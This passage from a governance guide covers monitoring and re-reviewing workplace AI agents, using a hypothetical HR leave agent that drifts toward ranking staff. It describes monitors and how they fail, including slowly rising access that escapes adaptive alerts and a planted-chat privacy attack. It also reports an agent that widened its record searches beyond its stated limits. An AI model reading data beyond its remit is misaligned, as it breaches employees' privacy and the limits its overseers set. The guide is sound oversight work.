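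Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model told to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however trivial, and recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". For the leave agent, "Does the answer compare, rate or recommend action about a named employee?" is a better question than "Which HR decision is this request for?", because the model can answer no to the first but might invent a decision to answer the second.

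An HR agent may trigger more false alarms than most agents. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and job applications, and suggests that the amount of personal information in these documents may be the reason. Leave requests also contain many names, dates and medical details.

### Checking what the agent looked up

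Reviewers who see only an agent's answers can miss drift that appears in its searches. For example, if a manager asks who could cover a shift on Thursday, the agent might read the whole team's absence records, including medical reasons, before replying with one name, and nothing in the reply would look wrong. When its purpose was stated, Voroshilov's agent widened its searches far more often than it emailed the wrong people.

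The log should show whose records the agent opened, which fields it read, and what it answered. A summary of one employee's absences should involve only that employee's records. If the agent begins opening twelve employees' records at a time, either managers are asking for something new or the agent is handling the same requests differently, and both are worth investigating.

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for such changes by recording how often, and in what order, an agent uses each tool while pursuing a given goal. It raises an alert when the pattern departs from the usual one by more than chance would explain. The system as a whole detected 99.8% of violations in 1,033 test scenarios, but one language model generated the scenarios and another scored the results, so its performance in a real office is unknown.

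Wang and colleagues adjust the alert level using recent variation in the agent's behaviour. This reduces false alarms, but an agent that opens slightly more records each month might never trigger an alert, because each increase becomes part of what counts as normal. An organisation can guard against this by also comparing the agent's behaviour each month with its behaviour in the first weeks after approval.

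### Measuring how often people overrule the agent

The third kind of monitoring tracks what people do with the agent's output. It matters most where a person is supposed to check the agent's work before it affects anyone. Suppose the company had approved edit 7, so that the agent drafts formal warnings and HR signs them off. The company would keep both the agent's draft and HR's final version of each warning. It would then sort the drafts by whether HR left them unchanged, reworded them slightly, changed their substance or rejected them. The override rate is the share that HR changed in substance or rejected.

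In the first month, HR officers might reject or substantially change 12 of every 100 drafts, and six months later only one. The agent may have improved, managers may have learned to submit only clear cases, or the officers may have stopped reading the drafts. If the officers now sign whatever arrives, the agent in effect decides who gets a warning. A low override rate is therefore ambiguous, but at edit 8, HR treated its record of nearly always approving the warnings as a reason to drop the check.

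To find out which explanation is right, the company can ask an experienced officer to decide a sample of cases from the underlying records, without seeing the agent's draft or her colleagues' decisions. If she would refuse 6 out of 50, about the same share as in the first month, the cases have probably not become clearer and her colleagues are missing things. The company can also check how long officers spend on each warning, since nobody can check a year of absences in ten seconds. It should also ask whether officers feel free to disagree, because case managers at naviHealth reportedly risked their jobs if they did.

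There is no normal override rate to aim for. The research group Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed US adults about their use of AI at work. Respondents reported using 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and substantially reworking or redoing 5%. These figures cover a range of office tasks, and for many of them accepting a decent draft is sensible. Setting a target for overrides would not help, because officers could meet it by rejecting a few warnings at random.

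People who approve an agent's actions less carefully may still be supervising it by interrupting when needed. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's research on its coding agent found that users approved 93% of its requests for permission. About 20% of new users let it approve everything automatically, and over 40% did so by their 750th session. But a summary of the research posted in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* adds that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, because they had moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looked wrong. An HR officer who receives a finished warning form has no work in progress to interrupt, so she has to catch the mistake when she reviews the form.

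### Protecting the people whose requests are monitored

Employees tell a leave agent about hospital treatment, pregnancies and deaths in the family, and customers tell a bank's agent about their debts. Collecting these messages to monitor the agent creates a new store of sensitive data, which people can then use for other purposes. For example, a manager might want to know who has been asking about long-term sick leave. The company therefore needs a separate purpose statement for the monitoring, in which it names the few people who may read the messages, says when it will delete them, and rules out using them to assess or discipline the people who wrote them. Staff and customers should know about the monitoring before it begins.

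Reviewers rarely need names, so software can replace them with labels such as "manager A" and "employee B", which still show whether someone is asking about herself or about another person. If a request seems to fall outside the agent's purpose, a reviewer can ask for permission to identify who sent it.

Some tools classify use without anybody reading the conversations. Anthropic's tool, originally called Clio and now Anthropic Insights, works in stages:

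1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers and discards any group with too few conversations or users.
3. A model writes a short description of each remaining group.
4. Another check removes descriptions that still contain private information.

A reviewer might then learn that 3% of requests compare team members' absences, without reading any of the requests. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented chats, the tool assigned 94% to the right category. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

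Discarding small groups also hides rare uses. If three managers make all 20 consequential requests in a week, those requests might never appear in the summaries. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool is not useful for finding rare patterns, even very consequential ones. When Anthropic investigates misuse, it turns off the minimum group sizes and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. A company could similarly give most reviewers only the summaries and let one or two people examine flagged requests.

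A summary without names can still reveal who it is about. In the appendix to its paper, Anthropic adopts three criteria from draft European guidelines on anonymous data: nobody should be able to single out a person in the data, link the data to other information about that person, or infer something specific about them. Specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the summaries Anthropic planned to publish, and failed. But those summaries came from hundreds of thousands of conversations by unconnected people. In a company, a description such as "warehouse staff asking about leave for fertility treatment" might cover three people, and their colleagues could probably guess who they were.

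Deliberate attacks are also possible. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a copy of Anthropic's system on invented medical chats and added chats designed to defeat its protections. Knowing only a person's age, sex and one symptom, they could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical against its own data, partly because the planted chats would have to be picked in a random sample from an enormous number of conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit at Imperial did not test for this kind of attack.

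That defence is weaker in an office, where a tool might analyse all 10,000 requests made in a week and any employee can add more. Annamalai and colleagues point out that some newer systems offer mathematical guarantees of privacy instead of relying on layers of filtering. A company whose tool lacks such a guarantee should restrict access to the summaries as it would to any other HR record.

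## Setting the threshold for re-review and carrying the review out

A quick check covers one edit, and monitoring covers what people have recently asked an agent to do. An organisation also has to decide when an agent has changed so much overall that its approval no longer describes it. It does this by setting a threshold, the level of change at which the whole agent must be re-reviewed. The threshold can be based on how serious the new use is, how many parts of the agent's purpose have changed, how many people it affects, or how long ago the last review was.

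### What to measure

A severity threshold requires a re-review as soon as an agent starts to contribute to a consequential decision, however small the edit. The first three of the seven questions for owners work this way, and they stop the leave agent at edit 5, when it begins to flag unusual absences. However, a severity threshold misses the edits that lead up to that point. By edit 5 the agent already has the HR records, the managers as users and a weekly schedule, and refusing one more sentence in its instructions may seem petty. The threshold also depends on somebody recognising that the new use is serious.

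Counting changed purpose fields catches this kind of preparation because it adds up edits that look harmless one at a time, but it gives serious and trivial changes the same weight.

Volume thresholds catch an agent that goes on doing the same thing to many more people. Suppose the company has 2,000 employees and, after edit 3, managers ask about 150 of them a month. After edit 4, the agent reports on all 2,000 every week. Requiring a re-review once an agent reports on more than 500 people a month would catch edit 4, which passed the seven questions. Robodebt's caseload grew as much as fiftyfold, so almost any volume threshold would have caught it. But the 500-person threshold would miss an agent that helps a manager choose which of 12 people to make redundant, because it affects too few people.

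Of these measures, only elapsed time doesn't depend on someone noticing a change. A yearly re-review can find unlogged edits, supplier updates and habits that the weekly samples missed. But it is slow. If the leave agent's owner makes one edit a month, HR drops its sign-off in the eighth month and the re-review happens four months later.

People also appear to miss yearly deadlines. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 audit reports from 2023 and found a 2024 successor for only 13. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, or posted the new report somewhere the researchers didn't look.

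An organisation can set all four thresholds and re-review an agent when it crosses any one of them. The field count depends on what the organisation compares the agent with.

### Counting changed fields

After each edit, someone compares the agent with the baseline and counts how many of the purpose statement's six fields now differ.

| Edit | Field it alters | Fields changed since the baseline |
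|---|---|---|
| 1. Access to HR records | Data | 1 |
| 2. Managers as users | Users | 2 |
| 3. Summaries of a named employee's absences | Whom the output is about | 3 |
| 4. Weekly summaries | None | 3 |
| 5. Flags on unusual absences | Kind of output | 4 |
| 6. Ranking | Kind of output, again | 4 |
| 7. Pre-filled warning form | What happens to the output | 5 |
| 8. No HR sign-off | Human step | 6 |

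Each edit alters at most one field, so a reviewer who looked at each edit alone would never count more than one change. With a threshold of three, the company has to re-review the agent at edit 3, two edits before the agent starts judging anyone. The reviewers would find that it reads HR records and tells managers about named staff. They could approve it on condition that the summaries contain only dates and totals, which edit 5 would then clearly breach.

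The count depends on a few conventions. At edit 1 the agent starts telling employees their own leave balance, which the table counts as a change of data only. A stricter reader would also count the output as changed, since it is now about a person and not just the company's rules, and this would bring the total to three at edit 2. The table also assumes that the weekly summaries reach managers on the same screen as before. Edit 8 is the hardest to classify because the baseline already required no human step, on the grounds that an explanation changes nobody's record. After edit 8 a warning can go on someone's record without HR having read it, so the table counts the field as changed. The company should write its conventions down, since an owner who wants to avoid a review will otherwise argue for whichever reading gives the lower number.

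A threshold of two would stop the agent at edit 2, which is probably too early because many useful agents gain some data and a new group of users. A threshold of four would stop it at edit 5, where the severity threshold stops it anyway. Three is a reasonable starting point, and a company can test it by working out the count for agents it already runs.

The count can miss a drastic change to a single field, leaving only the severity threshold to stop the edit. If the company had originally approved a different agent to give managers absence dates from HR records, an edit telling it to rank employees would change one field and score one. Edit 6 adds nothing to the leave agent's total because an earlier edit had already changed the kind of output.

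### Keeping the first baseline

Suppose the reviewers approve the leave agent at edit 3. The approved version becomes the new baseline, much as the baseline for a device moves forward when the FDA clears it again, and the count returns to zero. It stays there through edit 4, then rises to one at edit 5, two at edit 7 and three at edit 8. The next re-review under the field count would come only when HR drops its sign-off.

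The company can prevent this by keeping the first baseline as well as the latest one. Once an agent has crossed the threshold, each additional field that departs from the first baseline should require another re-review. For the leave agent, that means edits 5, 7 and 8. Reviewers should also see the first purpose statement each time, so they can ask whether anyone would have approved the current agent on the first day.

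An owner wouldn't be quite right to object that this counts properly approved changes against an agent, because a field that has already changed doesn't trigger another re-review through the field count. If the organisation deliberately gives an agent a new job, it could register the agent as a new one with its own first baseline. The inventory should then link the two entries, so that re-registering doesn't become an easy way to erase an agent's history.

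Old versions disappear quickly unless somebody has the job of keeping them. Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers and auditors posting each new bias audit at the same web address as the last, which overwrote the earlier audit. They had to drop one report from their data because it vanished before they had saved it properly. Where they had audits of a tool from two years, they often could not interpret a change in the results, because no version number showed whether the tool itself had changed.

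### Percentages in bank regulation

EU banks already work with numeric thresholds for changes to their models. With a supervisor's permission, a bank can use its own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default and how much it would lose if they did. It uses these estimates to calculate its risk-weighted exposures, a total in which riskier loans count for more. A lower total means the bank must hold less capital against losses, so it gains from any change that makes its loans look safer.

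The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014), which is still in force, sorts changes to credit models partly by how far they reduce risk-weighted exposures:

| Fall in risk-weighted exposures | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| 1.5% across the whole banking group, or 15% or more within the part the model covers | Obtain permission first |
| 5% or more within the part the model covers | Notify the supervisor two months ahead |
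| Less than that | Report the change afterwards, at least once a year |

The regulation also lists types of change that need permission or advance notice regardless of their numerical effect. A bank that is unsure how to classify a change must choose the strictest category that might apply.

The two percentages in the top row catch different changes. Suppose a banking group has €200 billion of risk-weighted exposures. If a change to its mortgage model reduces that model's exposures from €100 billion to €96 billion, the bank needs permission because the group total falls by 2%, even though the model's own total falls by only 4%. If a change to a small model for shipping loans reduces its exposures from €1 billion to €0.8 billion, the group total falls by just 0.1%, but the bank still needs permission because the model's own total falls by 20%. An organisation could similarly set two volume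 thresholds for agents, one for the total number of people affected and one for growth relative to the agent's approved use.

Article 3(3) forbids a bank to split one material change into several smaller ones, but the regulation compares exposures before and after each change, not with a fixed starting point. Suppose a bank makes four unrelated changes to the shipping model, a few months apart, and each reduces its exposures by 4%. None reaches 5%, so unless one of them is on the lists, the bank only has to report them afterwards. Together they reduce exposures by just over 15% (0.96^4 is about 0.85), which would have needed permission as a single change. The ban on splitting applies only if the four were really one change, which a supervisor may find hard to show.

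The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts these rules, has proposed a revision. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) keeps the percentages and says more about which changes to assess together. A bank would have to treat changes as a single change if they are made at the same time or are of the same nature. If it phases in a change over more than a year, it could assess the parts separately, provided it notifies the supervisor of its plan. Unrelated changes made months apart would still not be assessed together. The EBA's tracking page, *Regulatory Technical Standards on the conditions for assessing the materiality of extensions*, lists the revision as submitted to the Commission and not yet applicable.

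The EBA wrote the revision mainly because too many changes needed permission. Supervisors spent so much time on banks' applications that they had little left to investigate problems they had found themselves, and some approvals took several years. A bank that discovered a fault in its model could have to keep using the faulty version while it waited.

Banks asked the EBA to make the percentages the main test. The EBA partly agreed and shortened the list of changes that always need permission, but it would not drop the list. Relying on percentages alone would have exempted about 70% of the changes that had needed permission over the previous three years, which the EBA considered unwarranted. One reason is that a fundamental change to a model may have little effect on the figures today but a large one in a recession. The EBA also refused to require permission only when a change both appears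 on the list and exceeds a percentage, because a change that caused a large fall in exposures could then go through without permission if nobody had thought to list it.

Agents have no equivalent of risk-weighted exposures, a single figure that tracks what regulators worry about. The number of changed fields measures how far an agent has moved from its purpose but not how much harm it could do, so if percentages alone are inadequate for banks, a field count alone is likely to be worse for agents.

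The draft's treatment of safeguards would also suit an office. A bank would have to notify its supervisor before removing one of the tests it uses to check a model or lowering the pass mark, but it could report stricter checks afterwards. FDA can require a new submission even for a stronger safeguard, but a company that wants HR to check more warnings has little reason to delay the change.

### What a threshold costs

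An organisation can predict delays like those at the banks' supervisors with simple arithmetic. Suppose it runs 400 agents and their owners edit each one three times a month, making 1,200 edits. If 8% of the edits meet a trigger and each takes 20 minutes to check, the 96 checks take 32 hours. If a tenth of those lead to a 12-hour re-review, the 9.6 re-reviews a month take another 115 hours. The total is about 147 hours a month, roughly one person's full-time job. These figures are invented, and an organisation should replace them with its own.

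| Arrangement | Quick checks a month | Re-reviews a month | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: 4% checked, a tenth of those re-reviewed | 48 | 4.8 | 74 |
| Starting point: 8% checked, a tenth re-reviewed | 96 | 9.6 | 147 |
| More checks only: 20% checked, the same number re-reviewed | 240 | 9.6 | 195 |
| Lower re-review threshold: 8% checked, a quarter re-reviewed | 96 | 24 | 320 |
| Tighter throughout: 20% checked, a tenth re-reviewed | 240 | 24 | 368 |

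One re-review takes as long as 36 quick checks. Checking 144 more edits a month adds only 48 hours of work, so an organisation can set a low bar for which edits it checks. It has to set the threshold for re-review more carefully. If its reviewers can complete eight re-reviews a month and 9.6 arrive, about 19 agents will be waiting after a year, and their owners will be looking for ways to bypass the queue.

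A looser threshold saves 73 hours a month in this example, but the table cannot show what the organisation would miss. The organisation could estimate that by re-reviewing a few agents that fell just short of the threshold and seeing whether the reviewers would have changed anything.

The calculation leaves out the yearly re-review. Re-reviewing all 400 agents would take 4,800 hours a year, or 400 a month, which is nearly three times the hours needed for everything else at the starting point. Few organisations will commit that much time. They could keep the yearly re-review for agents that handle sensitive data or report on named people, which would take 60 hours a month if there are 60 of them. For each of the other 340, someone could spend 20 minutes a year comparing the running agent with its purpose statement, for a total of under ten hours a month.

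### The reviewers and their evidence

A re-review needs at least two people. One should understand the decision the agent may now affect. For the leave agent, that means someone who knows employment law and disciplinary procedure. The other should be able to run the agent and read its logs. Neither should report to the owner or have asked for the edit. They make a recommendation, and the approver named in the purpose statement decides. A staff representative should see the findings before that decision, because the staff being ranked will have thought of consequences that whoever requested the ranking missed.

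Banks applying for permission must already submit an independent validation report, along with the reason for the change, its scope, its measured effect and the old and new version numbers. Reviewers of an agent need a similar file:

- the first purpose statement, the latest one, and the edit log since the first approval;
- answers from the first approved version and the proposed one to the same invented requests;
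- a sample of real requests, with the records the agent opened for each;
- complaints, and the rate at which people overrule the agent;
- accounts from several people who receive the output of what they do with it.

The real requests matter because invented data can be meaningless. Gerchick and colleagues found one bias audit that used randomly generated applicant scores, and another in which every group had the same selection rate. The law also lets auditors pool data from many employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or no data from its own hiring.

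Missing information can matter as much as false information. These audits divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or exactly 0.8. But if another 20 applicants did not state their sex, the true ratio could be higher or lower. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate falls to 40/120 and the ratio to 0.67. If all 20 were women and the tool selected them, the rate rises to 60/120 and the ratio to 1.

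Of the 116 audits, 83% lacked information on race or sex for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of worst-case calculation and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they made the milder assumption that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the share was 28%. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely, but readers of the published ratios would not have known how uncertain those ratios were.

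The leave agent's reviewers would have the same difficulty checking whether it flags disabled employees more often, since many people never tell their employer about a disability. They should report how many employees they could not classify and how far those employees could change the result, and should not record the comparison as passed.

### What the agent may do during the review

If an edit triggers a re-review, the simplest rule is to hold the edit and keep the last approved version running. At edit 3, employees could keep asking about their own leave while managers waited for their summaries.

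Deciding what to do until the review is over is harder when monitoring has revealed a use that is already under way. If managers have been asking the agent for rankings, the company should block those requests and leave the rest of the agent running. Sometimes blocking a use might hurt people, for example if a hospital had come to rely on an agent to spot urgent referrals. The hospital could then keep the agent running during the review, with a staff member deciding every case from the original records.

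The restriction should last until the approver decides, even if the review overruns. An automatic end date would give an owner a reason to supply evidence slowly. Because the restriction has no end date, the organisation should give the reviewers a deadline, say ten working days, and hold a senior manager accountable for any overrun.

### Approve, narrow, roll back or retire

If the reviewers find the new use acceptable, the approver signs an updated purpose statement that includes any human step the reviewers relied on. The reviewed version then becomes the latest baseline.

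Narrowing will probably be the most common result, because owners usually have a real need but ask for more than it requires. At edit 3, for example, the approver could give the managers only a calendar of who is away. Limits like this should be set in the agent's permissions wherever possible, because Voroshilov's agent widened its searches under pressure even when its instructions stated the limits.

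The owner rolls back an agent by restoring an earlier snapshot. This suits an edit that should never have gone live, but it repairs only the agent. If the company discovered all eight edits at once and went back to the first baseline, HR would still have to delete the ranked lists managers had received, tell the employees concerned, and redecide each warning from the original records. Someone other than the manager who issued the warning should redecide it, since that manager has already seen the ranking.

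An organisation retires an agent when nobody needs it any longer, or when the organisation cannot make the agent's purpose acceptable at a reasonable cost. The owner switches the agent off and removes its access to data, and the organisation keeps its logs for as long as anyone might challenge a decision the agent influenced. The organisation should also search for copies of the agent.

The approver should give written reasons in every case, not just record "approved", so that a later reviewer can see, for example, why the agent was allowed to have HR records.

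### Owner self-assessment and independent review

Owners know their agents best, and it would be much cheaper to let them review themselves than to pay for independent re-reviews. They would also decide for themselves whether they had crossed the threshold for a review. New York City's hiring law is a useful test of leaving that decision to owners, because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

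New York City's Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. The law can therefore cover one employer but not another that uses identical software, depending on how each describes its hiring. Covered employers must publish a summary of the yearly bias audit and notify candidates.

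In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to look for these documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students covered 391 employers in late 2023. After checking the results, the researchers had audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. They also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer, in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

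These numbers don't show that hundreds of employers broke the law, because some may use no such tool and others may have notified candidates by email. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an employer that is exempt from one that is evading the rule. An organisation that lets owners judge their own agents would have the same problem. If 390 of its 400 owners reported that they had not crossed a threshold, it could not tell which of them were right and which were avoiding a re-review.

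Employers also have a reason to decide that they are exempt, because a published audit with poor results could help someone sue them for discrimination. Auditors have told researchers that some clients paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. An HR team has less at stake than a company facing a lawsuit, but it still wants its edit to go live.

Public bodies in California and elsewhere have had similar trouble with self-reporting. In 2026, the New York state comptroller, who audits public bodies, audited how New York City's agencies govern their AI. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city still had no complete inventory, relied on agencies to report their own tools, and carried out some risk assessments only voluntarily. The city replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number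 of tools.

Independent review is better only if the reviewers do it properly. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

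Both sets of reviewers were independent of the employers, so independence cannot explain the difference. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews but did not use it, and it did not consult the city's technology office. The true number of breaches is still unclear. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and declined to investigate all the potential problems fully. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, but would not set up a process to look for breaches that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. Stricter enforcement may now be coming, since WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect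 a more aggressive department, whose responsibilities extend well beyond hiring.

Even a paid outside auditor may be too lenient. One auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' sample declared that tools "passed" even though race or sex data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Under the law, employers commission and pay for their own audits. An organisation can avoid this arrangement by having its compliance team assign the reviewers and keep every report, including those the owner dislikes.

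On this evidence, owners should supply the facts and do the first sorting, and somebody else should decide. Checking the owners' sorting takes little time. In the worked example, 1,104 of the 1,200 monthly edits never reach a checker, and reading one in ten of those for five minutes each would take about nine hours, less than one re-review.

### Planting test edits

All of this can look sound on paper and fail in practice. The comptroller's auditors found one such failure when they called the city's 311 helpline with made-up complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt add that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Before the test, a lack of complaints could have been mistaken for evidence that there were no problems.

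An organisation can test its own arrangement by planting edits that ought to meet a trigger and seeing what happens. There seem to be no published results from doing this with agents, so the test calls are the closest evidence. Someone outside both the owners' and the reviewers' teams should prepare the edits, and a few owners have to cooperate by submitting them as their own. For the leave agent, a planted edit might:

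- tell the agent to rank five invented employees by absence;
- connect it to an empty folder labelled as sick-leave records;
- give access to a user group with no members;
- remove the sign-off from a form that goes nowhere.

Some of the planted edits should skip the log, to test whether the software detects an unapproved version. Others should come in a series of three, each changing one field, because a reviewer who catches every serious edit may still miss the combined effect of small ones. A few should be harmless, such as a corrected holiday date. If the checkers stop those too, they aren't separating harmful edits from harmless ones, and the share of planted edits they catch will overstate their performance.

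The planted edits must be harmless even if everyone misses them. They should affect only invented people and expire automatically after a month, and the person who planted them must be able to remove them immediately. Owners and reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when. The organisation should use the results to repair the process, not to discipline whoever missed an edit, or owners will refuse to take part.

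The main result is the share of planted edits that the checkers catch, which a small test measures only roughly. If they catch 16 of 20, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Even a process that misses one edit in seven would catch all 20 nearly 5% of the time. Planting five edits a month gives 60 results in a year, and checking them takes less than two hours a month.

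How long the checkers take also matters, and is best expressed as what the agent would have done in the meantime. If they find a planted ranking after nine days, every manager would already have received at least one weekly message. A median can hide the worst cases, so the organisation should also report the longest delay and count any edit that nobody found as missed.

For each miss, somebody should trace where the edit got through. Lowering the threshold would not help if the owner answered a question wrongly, the software didn't record the change, or the request sat in a checker's inbox while they were on holiday.
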